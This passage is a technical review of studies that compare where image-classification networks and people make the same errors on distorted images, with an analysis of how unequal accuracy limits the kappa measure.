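The 16 networks in the main comparison all learned from the same photographs and labels, so the labels might have caused their shared errors. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested this with eight self-supervised networks and 24 trained with labels.

On cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes, a self-supervised network and a label-trained one had as high a kappa as two networks trained the same way. Kappa between either type of network and people was much lower.

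The experiment makes it unlikely that learning from labels throughout the network causes the shared errors. Labels could still contribute, because the last layer of a self-supervised network learns from labelled photographs to connect the network's internal descriptions to category names. Both groups had also learned from ImageNet. The self-supervised networks were all versions of ResNet-50, while the others came from 11 families, so many of the pairs differed in design as well as in training and still had similar errors.

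Like the label-trained networks, most of the self-supervised networks relied more on texture than on shape. Their accuracy on twelve kinds of distortion was also within the range of the label-trained networks. The exception was SimCLR, a method that the researchers tested in three network sizes. It did much better than the others on uniform noise, low contrast and images with only fine detail. Its training had included blurred and recoloured copies of photographs but none of these three distortions. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from the self-supervised task or from the alterations to the training photographs.

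Under strong noise, even SimCLR gave one answer to most images. The largest SimCLR network and two other self-supervised networks answered "clock" most often, while a ResNet-50 trained with labels answered "knife" most often. People spread their errors fairly evenly over the categories.

### Why people agree with each other less than networks do

Kappa may be higher between networks than between people partly because a person's answers vary even when the image is the same. The 2020 comparison could not measure this variation because each person saw each image only once, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences in how people see.

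In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle repeated the edge-drawing experiment online with 45 people, each of whom saw 80 of the drawings twice. The drawings appeared for 50 milliseconds, a quarter of the original time. Kappa between a person's first and second answers to the same drawings was only 0.54. Kappa between different people was 0.31, almost the same as in the original experiment.

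Two people who were identical except for random variation would therefore have had a kappa of about 0.54 on these drawings, compared with 1 for two identical networks. The usual correction for unreliable measurements divides the agreement between people (0.31) by each person's agreement with themselves (0.54). This gives about 0.57, which is higher than the average of 0.48 between networks on the same kind of image. The comparison is rough, because the viewing conditions differed and people may have remembered some drawings the second time, but it removes most of the reason to think that people differ from each other more than networks do.

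Alvarez and Konkle reach a similar conclusion with their own measure. For a network, they subtract the highest score of any wrong category from the score of the right one to measure how clearly the network recognised the image. For people, they use the share who were right. They then correlate these values across images. By this measure, people agreed with each other more than networks did in all three of the 2020 experiments, and the gap between networks and people was at least as large as before.

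That result probably overstates how much individual people agree. The human figure is a correlation between the averages of two groups, while the networks were compared one by one. Averaging removes real differences between people as well as random variation, so the correlation between two groups rises as the groups get larger, even if the people in them differ greatly. Averages over groups of networks would probably also agree more closely than single networks do.

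### A network modelled on the brain

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. It is recurrent, meaning that signals pass through some of its layers more than once. Its developers used the Brain-Score benchmark to choose among hundreds of designs, and called the result the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the brain's main pathway for recognising objects. CORnet-S also reproduced some of the differences in how long monkeys need to recognise particular images.

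On the cue-conflict images, its kappas were close to those of ordinary networks:

| Pair of observers | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S and ResNet-50 each classified about 230 of the 1,280 images correctly. Their kappa of 0.711 means that they were both right on about 176 images, compared with about 41 that would be expected if their errors were independent. The two networks also had nearly the same shape bias and similar accuracy at each strength of eight other distortions. Across the 16 standard networks, Brain-Score's measures were at most weakly related to kappa with people.

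CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had the same accuracy, so unequal accuracy cannot have affected the comparison. Recurrence did not make CORnet-S fail more like people than an ordinary network did, at least on these images. Geirhos and colleagues say that recurrence may help in other conditions, particularly with difficult images.

AlexNet, from 2012, had a higher kappa with people than CORnet-S did. The difference of 0.014 corresponds to about six more images, out of 1,280, on which AlexNet and an average person were both right. That is too few to show that AlexNet's errors were more like people's.

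Every kappa between CORnet-S and a person was lower than every kappa between two people. Unequal accuracy could produce much of this gap, so it may be weaker evidence of a difference than it looks.

### How much unequal accuracy explains

The 2020 paper does not report kappa ceilings for particular pairs, but they can be calculated from its accuracies. The table gives the ceiling for an average person paired with ResNet-50, the range across all 16 networks, and the average ceiling for pairs of people.

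| Images | ResNet-50 and a person | All 16 networks and a person | Two people | Actual kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Edge drawings | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.55 | 0.19 to 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

On the edge drawings and the cue-conflict images, no network could have agreed with an average person as closely as people agreed with each other. ResNet-50 recognised about 22 of the 160 edge drawings, and an average person would have recognised 19 or 20 of those by chance. The overlap could therefore exceed chance by only about three drawings, so a kappa near zero was almost inevitable.

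On the cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's kappa with people is 0.068, more than half of its ceiling of 0.12, whereas the kappa between people is only about 43% of its ceiling. An average person was right on about 208 (90%) of the 230 images that ResNet-50 got right, compared with 78% of all the images. So the images on which ResNet-50 chose the shape were also easier than average for people.

This does not show that ResNet-50 resembled people more than people resembled each other. ResNet-50 was right on so few images that they could have been only the easiest ones, which nearly everyone would have recognised. Two people who are each right on more than three quarters of the images need to agree about the harder ones too for their consistency to be high, and random variation matters more on those. But the low kappa is not evidence of near-chance agreement, although Geirhos and colleagues took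 it to be. The clearest difference between people and ResNet-50 on these two kinds of image is in accuracy, and error consistency adds little to it. People recognised 87% of the edge drawings, while ResNet-50 recognised 14%.

Low ceilings also affect another of the paper's findings. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet had a higher kappa with people:

- On cue-conflict images and edge drawings, there was no relationship. ImageNet accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in kappa.
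- On silhouettes, kappa rose with ImageNet accuracy, which explained about 25% of the variation.
- On ordinary photographs, kappa fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, and accuracy explained about 21% of the variation.

The paper concludes from the first result that eight years of progress had not made networks fail more like people. But when every ceiling is below 0.2, an improvement would be hard to see. The rise on silhouettes may simply reflect higher ceilings. The weakest network on silhouettes, a version of SqueezeNet with 24% accuracy, had a ceiling of 0.19, while ResNet-152, with 56% accuracy, had one of 0.59. If every network had reached the same fraction of its ceiling, kappa would still have tripled between these two. The statistical test also overstates the evidence, because it treats 160 overlapping pairs as independent.

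On ordinary photographs, once networks become more accurate than people, a lower ceiling would reduce their error consistency with people. If a person is right on 96% of the photographs, the ceiling is 1 for a network that is also right on 96%, but only 0.39 for one that is right on 99%.

These objections apply much less to the agreement among networks. The networks had fairly similar accuracies, so the ceilings on their kappas were high, and low ceilings could only have reduced those kappas. The doubt about guessing habits remains for the edge drawings but does not affect the high kappa on silhouettes.

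The silhouette experiment is the most useful of the three for studying the gap between networks and people. The actual kappa between people was 0.48, and five networks have ceilings above that, including ResNet-50 at 0.55. The other 11 could not have reached the human level with an average person, so their failure to do so is uninformative. Even for ResNet-50, 0.48 is a demanding standard, because pairs of people have a higher ceiling. The kappa between people was about 60% of that ceiling, and the same share of ResNet-50's ceiling would be about 0.33. Unequal accuracy would not explain a kappa well below that. The paper describes the gap between networks and people as narrowing on silhouettes, but it plots the kappas of individual networks without printing their values. The data are public, so other researchers can check each pair against its own ceiling.

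People and networks were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, which avoids most of the problem. Geirhos and colleagues report that the gap in error consistency between networks and people was as large on these photographs as on the cue-conflict images and edge drawings, and here low ceilings on kappa cannot explain it. This is the best evidence in the study that networks and people fail on different images, but it rests on very few failures. Two observers with 96% accuracy each fail on four photographs in 100, and they share about 1.6 of those failures if their kappa is 0.37 and about 0.2 if it is zero. The human-human baseline comes from only one pair, so a few lapses of attention by either person could have changed it considerably.

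## Repeating the comparison with larger training sets and other kinds of network

The 16 networks in the 2020 comparison were all convolutional and had all learned from ImageNet, so their shared errors might have been peculiar to that design or that training set. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested a much wider range of 52 networks on all 17 image sets of the model-vs-human toolbox. The human data were the 85,120 trials from 90 observers described earlier. The networks were:

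- 24 convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training
- eight self-supervised networks, including three sizes of SimCLR
- five ResNet-50s with adversarial training of increasing strength, starting from zero
- five vision transformers, two of which had first learned from 14 million images
- six BiT-M networks, which are ResNets trained on 14 million images
- Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images with labels that another network had assigned
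- two SWSL networks, which are convolutional and learned from 940 million images, largely with hashtags as labels
- CLIP, with 400 million images and their text descriptions

### Higher accuracy without human-like errors

The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the image sets. Average accuracy across all the networks ranged from 40% to 83%, compared with 72% for people. Every network's kappa with people was much lower than the human-human baseline of 0.43. CLIP had the highest, 0.281, and the other 51 networks ranged from 0.138 to 0.252.

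| Network | Training images | Average accuracy | Typical accuracy gap with a person | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 15 points | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 (standard width) | 14 million | 67% | 18 points | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50% | 29 points | 0.240 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 70% | 17 points | 0.237 |
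| Large vision transformer | 1.3 million | 71% | 18 points | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 68% | 20 points | 0.211 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 29 points | 0.208 |
| Large vision transformer, more data | 14 million | 73% | 19 points | 0.206 |
| SimCLR, largest version | 1.3 million | 68% | 27 points | 0.179 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 20 points | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 34 points | 0.165 |

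The typical gap is the square root of a measure in the paper, the average squared difference between the network's accuracy and each person's in each condition. It shows how closely the two matched in individual conditions, which the average accuracy can hide. For example, the largest SimCLR network and the SWSL ResNet-50 both averaged 68% accuracy, but SimCLR's accuracy was much further from people's in a typical condition.

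Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the 52 kappas. Networks with larger training sets had a higher kappa with people. Transformers had a higher kappa than convolutional networks, but this difference was less clear. The model explained about half of the variation. It treats the networks as independent, although many belong to the same family, and it puts training sets of 14 million and 940 million images in the same group.

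The results are less consistent when networks of the same design are compared. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images had almost the same average kappa as one trained on ImageNet alone, 0.211 compared with 0.208. More data raised the large vision transformer's accuracy, but its kappa was slightly lower. The BiT-M version of ResNet-101, however, had a higher kappa than the standard version, 0.252 compared with 0.192.

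The order of networks with similar kappas in this table is not worth interpreting, because two networks with the same design and training photographs can differ by 0.03. The network with adversarial training of strength zero is an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, like the ResNet-50 in the table, but its kappa was 0.178, which is 0.03 lower.

The adversarially trained networks show a larger change. Kappa rose from 0.178 to 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and 0.240 as the training got stronger. Accuracy stayed near 55% for the first three networks and then fell to 50%, and the typical accuracy gap with people was about the same for the strongest training as for none. The kappa ceiling therefore probably did not rise, so these networks must have failed on somewhat more of the images that people fail on. Their shape bias also rose steadily with the strength of the training. They were no better at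 recognising distorted images in general, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

The 2021 study also showed that SimCLR had done unusually well on some distortions because its training photographs had been blurred and recoloured, not because it learned without labels. Networks that learned from labels did equally well on distorted images when their training photographs had been altered in the same way.

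### Sketches

Networks of different designs shared errors most clearly on the sketches. When Geirhos and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair of observers, most networks formed a single cluster with high kappas, whether they were standard, self-supervised, adversarially trained or transformers. Kappa was 0.74 between two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and still 0.67 between ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which processes images very differently. On edge drawings, the transformer's kappa with ResNet-50 was only 0.41, compared with 0.68 between the two convolutional networks.

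People formed a separate cluster, with high kappas among themselves and low ones with most networks. CLIP, SWSL and some other networks with large training sets fell between people and the standard networks. Some of these agreed more with people than with standard networks, which no earlier network had done, and their kappas with people were close to the human-human baseline.

Part of this shift could come from accuracy. People were better at sketches than standard networks, and networks with large training sets had largely caught up with people. If one of these networks is right on 85% of the sketches and a standard network on 55%, their kappa can be at most 0.35. The first network's kappa with people who are also right on 85% could be as high as 1. A network that becomes more accurate therefore tends to score as less consistent with the weaker networks and more consistent with people, even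 if it has no special resemblance to people.

But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee a high kappa. To come close to the human-human baseline, CLIP and SWSL had to fail on many of the sketches that people failed on. This is the strongest sign of human-like errors in the 2021 results, although sketches may have been familiar to these networks. *LAION-C* cites evidence that image sets defined by an artistic style overlap with large web collections.

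### Why 12 image sets and five gave different results

The near-human result on sketches seems to conflict with the large average gap. Geirhos and colleagues looked at the image sets separately and found two patterns:

- On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred (low-pass) images, people were more accurate than most networks. Here a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its kappa with people.
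- On the other 12 sets, the best networks were more accurate than people. Here more accurate networks did not have a higher kappa, and the gap to the human-human baseline remained large.

They described the result as partly a success and partly a failure. Better networks made errors more like people's on five kinds of image, but on the other 12 only their accuracy improved.

Differences in accuracy between people and networks could produce much the same two patterns. The five sets differ from the 12 in whether people or the best networks were more accurate, and accuracy also determines the kappa ceiling. The following table uses invented accuracies to illustrate the ceiling for different networks, on images that people get right 80% of the time and on images that they get right 65% of the time.

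| Network's accuracy | Ceiling, people at 80% | Ceiling, people at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Suppose every network reaches 40% of its ceiling, so that none is closer to people than the others once accuracy is taken into account. On one of the five sets, with people at 80% and networks between 20% and 80%, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.40, and accuracy would predict kappa very well. On one of the other 12, with people at 65% and networks between 40% and 95%, kappa would rise from 0.21 to 0.36 and then fall to 0.07, so it would not increase steadily with accuracy across all the networks.

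The SWSL ResNet-50 fits this account. Geirhos and colleagues report that it came close to CLIP on the five sets and was well ahead of standard networks. Yet its average kappa over all 17 sets was only 0.003 higher than the standard ResNet-50's, so its kappa must have been lower on some of the other 12. If it gained 0.12 on each of the five, it must have lost an average of about 0.05 on the others. Its kappa would fall like this if it exceeded human accuracy on those 12 sets.

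Unequal accuracy may well explain the trends within the two groups of image sets and part of the gap on the 12 sets, but probably not all of such a large gap. The networks' accuracies ranged from well below people's to well above, so some networks were about as accurate as people and had high ceilings. CLIP's accuracy typically differed from people's by 15 points, which still allows a kappa far above its average of 0.281. If a person is right on 72% of the images, the ceiling is 0.68 for a network that is 15 points less accurate and 0.56 for one that is 15 points more accurate.

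A better test would plot each network's kappa in each condition as a share of its ceiling. If this removed the relationship between accuracy and kappa on the five sets, the apparent success there would reflect only higher accuracy.

### CLIP and Noisy Student

Noisy Student was the most accurate network, at 83% compared with 73% for the next best. It also had the highest observed agreement with people, 76.4%, just ahead of CLIP's 75.8%. But it agreed with people so often mainly because both were usually right, and its kappa was only 0.169, 45th out of 52.

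Geirhos and colleagues concluded from this contrast that CLIP's large training set was probably not the reason for its high kappa, since Noisy Student had learned from nearly as many images. They cautioned that the two also had different kinds of labels, with CLIP's coming from the web and Noisy Student's from another network.

Much of the difference in kappa between CLIP and Noisy Student probably comes from their unequal accuracy. At their average accuracies, the highest possible kappa is about 0.97 for CLIP and 0.69 for Noisy Student. If Noisy Student had reached the same fraction of its maximum as CLIP, its kappa would have been about 0.20. On this rough estimate, unequal accuracy accounts for 0.08 of the 0.11 difference between the two kappas. It probably accounts for more, because Noisy Student must have been close to 100% accurate in the easier conditions, where the maximum kappa is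 very low. Its low kappa is therefore poor evidence that its errors were less human-like than those of other networks, or that a large training set has no effect.

Comparing CLIP with the large vision transformer trained only on ImageNet is more informative. Both were right on 71% of the images, but CLIP's kappa was 0.06 higher. CLIP was also slightly closer to people's accuracy in a typical condition, 15 points away instead of 18, which would have slightly raised the highest kappa it could reach. The difference in kappa is about twice that between the two ordinary ResNet-50s, so CLIP's errors were probably somewhat more like people's than the transformer's were.

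### Larger networks and image generators

Later networks learned from more data than CLIP and had many more adjustable parameters. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* lists results for several of them on the same 17 image sets. ViT-22B, a vision transformer that Dehghani and colleagues presented in 2023, has 22 billion parameters. OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14 learned from about two billion images, five times as many as the original CLIP.

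The list also includes Imagen, a Google system that generates pictures from text. Imagen learned to remove noise from pictures with the help of a description. To classify an image with it, researchers add noise to the image and have Imagen remove it once for each category, using the category's name as the description. The name that leads to the best reconstruction is the answer. Classifiers of this kind are called generative because they rely on a model of what pictures of each category look like, whereas ordinary, discriminative classifiers learn only to tell the categories apart. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in 2023 that Imagen's errors were the most human-like yet.

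| Observer | Kappa with people | Ceiling from average accuracy | Average accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | – | 72% | 96% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.78 | 80% | 87% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 78% | 60% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.98 | 71% | 99% |
| OpenCLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.92 | 75% | 91% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 1 | 72% | 96% |

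The ceilings in the table are too high because they come from average accuracies, but they are still useful for comparing the models. ViT-22B and OpenCLIP had about the same kappa as the original CLIP despite their size, but they were more accurate than people, which lowered their ceilings. Imagen was about as accurate as people. Kappa was nearly the same share of the ceiling for ViT-22B, OpenCLIP and Imagen, at 33%, 33% and 32%. Imagen's higher kappa may therefore come entirely from its lower accuracy.

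Shape bias does not predict kappa well in this table. ViT-22B had a much higher shape bias than OpenCLIP but a slightly lower kappa. Imagen chose the shape more often than people do, but its kappa was well below theirs.

Jaini and colleagues had suggested that Imagen might behave like people because of the noise in its training or because it learned to generate images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* offers a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks each test image from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before processing it, which removes fine detail. When the researchers shrank the images for OpenCLIP, which is not generative, its kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's. Blurring the images raised kappa further, as described earlier. Kappa also rose for most of the other networks they tried, including ResNets, BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student.

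The test with 64 by 64 pixels is the fairest of these, because the researchers took the size from Imagen. They chose the strength of blur by trying several on the benchmark, which tends to raise the score. A filter that they trained on the benchmark's images and human answers did slightly better still, with a kappa of 0.38, but they had no separate images to test it on.

Reducing the images is thus enough to give an ordinary classifier a kappa as high as Imagen's, so there is no longer a reason to credit Imagen's kappa to generative training. Whether the reduction caused Imagen's kappa is still unknown, because nobody compared Imagen's answers with and without it.

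The researchers suggest that blur helps because people do not see all the fine detail either. The eye's optics blur the image, and when an image is shown for only 200 milliseconds, the visual system is less sensitive to fine detail than to coarse structure. The blur that best matched measurements of this sensitivity from 1979 was about as strong as the blur that gave OpenCLIP its highest kappa. Filtering the images directly by the measured sensitivity gave practically the same kappa, 0.365. This is some evidence that the filter does more than lower the network's accuracy to the human level, although it does that too.

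If they are right, some of the gap in the 2021 results reflects a difference in what people and networks could see in the images, not in how they recognised objects. On blurred images, OpenCLIP's error consistency with people was still below the human-human baseline, at 0.37 compared with 0.43, even though its average accuracy matched people's.

### One design, from classifying to generating

Imagen and an ordinary classifier differ in design, size and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of generative training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by training eleven networks of the same design on the same ImageNet photographs, varying only how much of the training was generative (*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, 2026).

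The method uses the fact that a classifier's scores can serve two purposes. Comparing the scores for the different categories gives the probability of each category for a given image. Adding them up, after an exponential transformation, gives a measure of how probable the image itself is. The two are parts of the same quantity:

log P(image, category) = log P(category | image) + log P(image)

Maximising the first term on the right is ordinary classifier training. To maximise the second, the network has to learn what photographs look like. It does so by raising the probability of real photographs and lowering that of images produced from its own current scores. A mixing value α sets the balance:

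training goal = (1 − α) × classification term + α × generative term

The researchers rescaled the generative term to give it an influence comparable to that of the discriminative term, and they increased α from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative) in steps of 0.1. Generative training requires a lot of computation, so the networks received a compressed version of each photograph instead of its pixels. Even then, each of the eleven networks took up to four or five days to train on one processor.

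On the model-vs-human images, kappa with people was highest at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6 and lower at both ends. The best mixed networks scored below Imagen and Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and so also below the human-human baseline. Chang Ortega and colleagues give that baseline as about 0.39 instead of 0.43, and they show the individual kappas only in graphs. Shape bias rose steadily with α and came close to 70% in the best mixed networks.

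| What the researchers compared with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Image regions used to recognise an object | 0.3 |
| Judgements of how glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Right and wrong answers on the model-vs-human images (kappa) | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Judgements of how similar two image patches look | 0.6 |
| Spread of answers on ambiguous photographs | 0.8 |

Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision requires a balance of the two kinds of training. The kappa results support this more strongly at α = 0 than at α = 1. At α = 0, the network is an ordinary classifier, so its lower kappa suggests that some generative training helps. At α = 1, the part of the network that chooses a category was untrained and still had random settings, so the network could only guess. This keeps its kappa near zero whatever it has learned about images.

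Accuracy may also affect kappa for the networks in between. The weight on classification shrinks as α rises, so training does much less to teach the categories to a network at 0.9 than to one at 0.5. If its accuracy on distorted images is lower, its ceiling is too, and kappa would fall even if its errors were no less human-like. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to compare each of the eleven kappas with its ceiling. They also trained only two networks for each value of α, which is few for locating a peak.

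A loss of fine detail before processing may explain Imagen's result, but it cannot explain the differences among the eleven networks, because they all received images in the same compressed form.

### Distortions that web-trained networks have not seen

*LAION-C* compared 58 image networks with 19 people on its six artificial distortions, which should be very rare on the web. The table below gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

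| Observer | All | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard | Geometric shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47 | 51 | 44 | 71 | 53 | 34 | 29 |
| Best person | 55 | 58 | 55 | 79 | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| EVA-G (very large transformer) | 68 | 49 | 54 | 71 | 97 | 81 | 53 |
| ViT-H (OpenCLIP, then ImageNet) | 57 | 45 | 51 | 70 | 88 | 64 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 7 |
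| GPT-4o | 54 | 43 | 45 | 65 | 80 | 54 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 84 | 61 | 38 |

The best networks were more accurate than the best person overall. Their advantage was largest on the checkerboards and on pictures covered with shapes or stickers. On mosaics and glitched pictures, most networks were still worse than people. Almost nothing of the object is visible in the covered pictures at the highest strengths, so the developers suspect that networks recognise some of them from the remaining background.

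Kappa between networks and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 in the developers' graph of the model families, although their main text gives the range as 0 to 0.4. Families such as EVA and ViT rivalled or exceeded human accuracy, but their errors did not closely match people's. The developers concluded that networks had become more accurate since 2021 without becoming more human-like, and that higher accuracy now indicates a less human-like way of seeing.

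These kappas support a weaker conclusion because they have no human-human baseline. They are also hard to compare with those from 2021, because the developers do not mention calculating kappa separately for each strength of distortion, and pooling the strengths would inflate it. For example, if two observers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in equal steps over the five strengths, and their failures were otherwise independent, their pooled kappa would be 0.18.

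Unequal accuracy has the opposite effect, and the size of that effect depends on the distortion. On the checkerboards, EVA-G was right on 97% of the pictures and the average person on 53%, so kappa can't exceed 0.06. On the glitched pictures, each was right on 71%, and on the mosaics they were only two points apart, so kappa can be close to 1. Calculating kappa separately for these two distortions, at each strength, would be a much better test of whether large networks fail on the same unfamiliar images as people.

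### Multimodal models

Every kappa in this section comes from an image classifier or an image generator used as one. None of these studies reports a kappa between people and a general-purpose multimodal model, which takes both text and images and answers in words. *LAION-C* tested the accuracy of two such models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found them slightly more accurate than the average person and slightly less accurate than the most accurate person. Similar accuracy makes a high kappa possible but does not show that there is one.

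*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares people's descriptions of scenes with those from a decade of models. On one of its two image collections, models that predate multimodal language models gave significantly worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones, while the newer models' descriptions were similar to people's. The researchers also sorted the models' errors into kinds, such as failing to mention an object that people consider relevant. The study measures how similar the descriptions are and which errors the models make, but not whether a model and a person fail on the same images.

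Measuring that would not require a new method. *LAION-C* gave GPT-4o and Gemini the 16 categories with a short explanation of each, told them to guess if unsure, and asked for a single word. This produces one answer per image, as error consistency requires, without converting from 1,000 classes. The two models answered 48,000 of the images, and if the images shown to people were chosen at random, about 4,200 of those also have a human answer. That is enough for a fairly precise kappa, though there would still be no human-human baseline. The model-vs-human images would provide one, but a multimodal model may have seen similar distortions, or even the images themselves, in training.

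## Finding out why networks share errors

Standard networks of very different designs fail on many of the same distorted images. Most of them were trained on ImageNet, so their training images are an obvious possible cause. Some images may also be hard for almost any observer. How developers alter and label the training photographs, or the task they train the network to do, could also contribute.

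### The same photographs, the same shortcuts

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts, such as labelling boats by the water around them. Networks with different designs, including more flexible ones such as transformers, may learn this shortcut from the same photographs and then all fail on a drawing of a boat without water. The hypothesis also fits an earlier finding that small image changes calculated to make one network fail often make others fail too.

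Geirhos and colleagues derived two predictions. The first was that changing a network's training images would lower its kappa with ResNet-50 more than changing its design would. They tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, which contains stylised versions of the ImageNet photographs. The second was that ResNet-50 would agree more with a flexible network than with one that cannot learn most of the same cues. They tested this with a small vision transformer and BagNet-9, which can use only patches of nine by nine pixels.

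| Network paired with ResNet-50 | Sketch | Stylised | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (different design, same images) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions hold on all five image sets, although the difference is small on silhouettes in the first test and on cue-conflict images in the second. Geirhos and colleagues say they found the first pattern with other networks too.

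### Different training images also change accuracy

The stylised training made the network much more accurate on some of these images, and the highest kappa two networks can reach is lower when their accuracies differ. Geirhos and colleagues had reported the network's accuracy on edge drawings (49%) and silhouettes (44%) in 2018. For cue-conflict images, we have only a rough figure of about 54%, which Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues reported in *BiasBed* (2022) for a ResNet-50 they trained on the same stylised pictures. Together with the accuracies of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 from the 2020 comparison, these figures give approximate kappa ceilings for three of the five image sets.

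| Images | Paired with ResNet-50 | Accuracies | Kappa | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | VGG-16 | 14% and 22% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93% |
| Edge | Stylised training | 14% and 49% | 0.10 | 0.29 | 34% |
| Silhouette | VGG-16 | 54% and 47% | 0.71 | 0.86 | 82% |
| Silhouette | Stylised training | 54% and 44% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Cue conflict | VGG-16 | 18% and 14% | 0.59 | 0.85 | 69% |
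| Cue conflict | Stylised training | 18% and 54% | 0.27 | 0.32 | 86% |

On cue-conflict images, the kappa of 0.27 is low, but it is close to the highest value possible for two networks with such different accuracies. The standard ResNet-50 recognised the shape in about 230 of the 1,280 images. The network with stylised training recognised about 215 of those and several hundred others. The networks differ mainly in how many images they get right, so kappa adds little information beyond the difference in accuracy.

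However, the higher accuracy is evidence for the shortcut hypothesis. If networks fail on cue-conflict images because of a texture shortcut, training without that shortcut should remove many of the failures, as it did here. VGG-16, which learned from ordinary photographs, still had most of them. Comparing accuracies would have shown this without error consistency.

The edge drawings provide better evidence that the training images affect which pictures a network recognises. Of the 22 or so drawings that ResNet-50 recognised, VGG-16 recognised about 21 and the network with stylised training about 15. If errors had been independent, VGG-16 would have recognised about 5 of them and the network with stylised training about 11. ResNet-50's accuracy on these drawings was 18% in the 2018 experiments, instead of 14%. Using the 18% figure would raise the second ceiling to 0.37 and make the contrast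 slightly larger.

But the contrast is based on few drawings, and ResNet-50 and VGG-16 could agree partly because they guess in similar ways. A network that recognises half of the drawings guesses less often.

The 2021 paper does not list the accuracies on stylised images separately, but the gap between the two networks was probably very large. When choosing among 1,000 classes, the standard ResNet-50 had the right one among its five best guesses for 16.4% of stylised photographs, compared with 79.0% for the network trained on such pictures. If the accuracies on 16 categories were equally far apart, kappa could be at most about 0.10, so the measured value of 0.09 would be almost no evidence about the cause of the errors.

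### Why silhouettes are the exception

The comparison is fairest on silhouettes, the only one of the three sets on which the two ResNet-50s had similar accuracy. It gives almost no sign that the training images matter. Kappa was 0.67 when the training images changed and 0.71 when the design changed, each a little over four fifths of its ceiling.

This result is compatible with the shortcut hypothesis. A silhouette has no texture, so a network that relies on texture can't benefit from its shortcut, and a network trained without the shortcut has no advantage. Both have to use the outline, and some outlines are more distinctive than others. The network with stylised training was ten points worse.

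Stylised training more than tripled accuracy on edge drawings, though, which also have no texture. This is possibly because edge drawings keep the lines inside an object, which a silhouette loses. Stylised training might have taught the network to use those lines without improving its use of the outer contour. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it came after the result, so it can't count as a successful prediction of the hypothesis.

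### A network that sees only small patches

Unequal accuracy is also a problem for the second test. In a silhouette, a patch of nine by nine pixels shows only black, white or a short piece of contour, so BagNet-9 has very little to recognise. If BagNet-9 were right on 10% of the silhouettes, its kappa with ResNet-50 could be at most 0.17, and the actual kappa was 0.14. On stylised photographs, BagNet-9 had the right class among its five best guesses only 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

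This may explain why the second prediction barely held on cue-conflict images. ResNet-50 recognises few of their shapes, so even a weak network can have similar accuracy. If BagNet-9 were right on 10% of these images, the ceiling would be about 0.67, far higher than on silhouettes. The difference on edge drawings, 0.41 compared with 0.32, could be due to chance because there are only 160 images.

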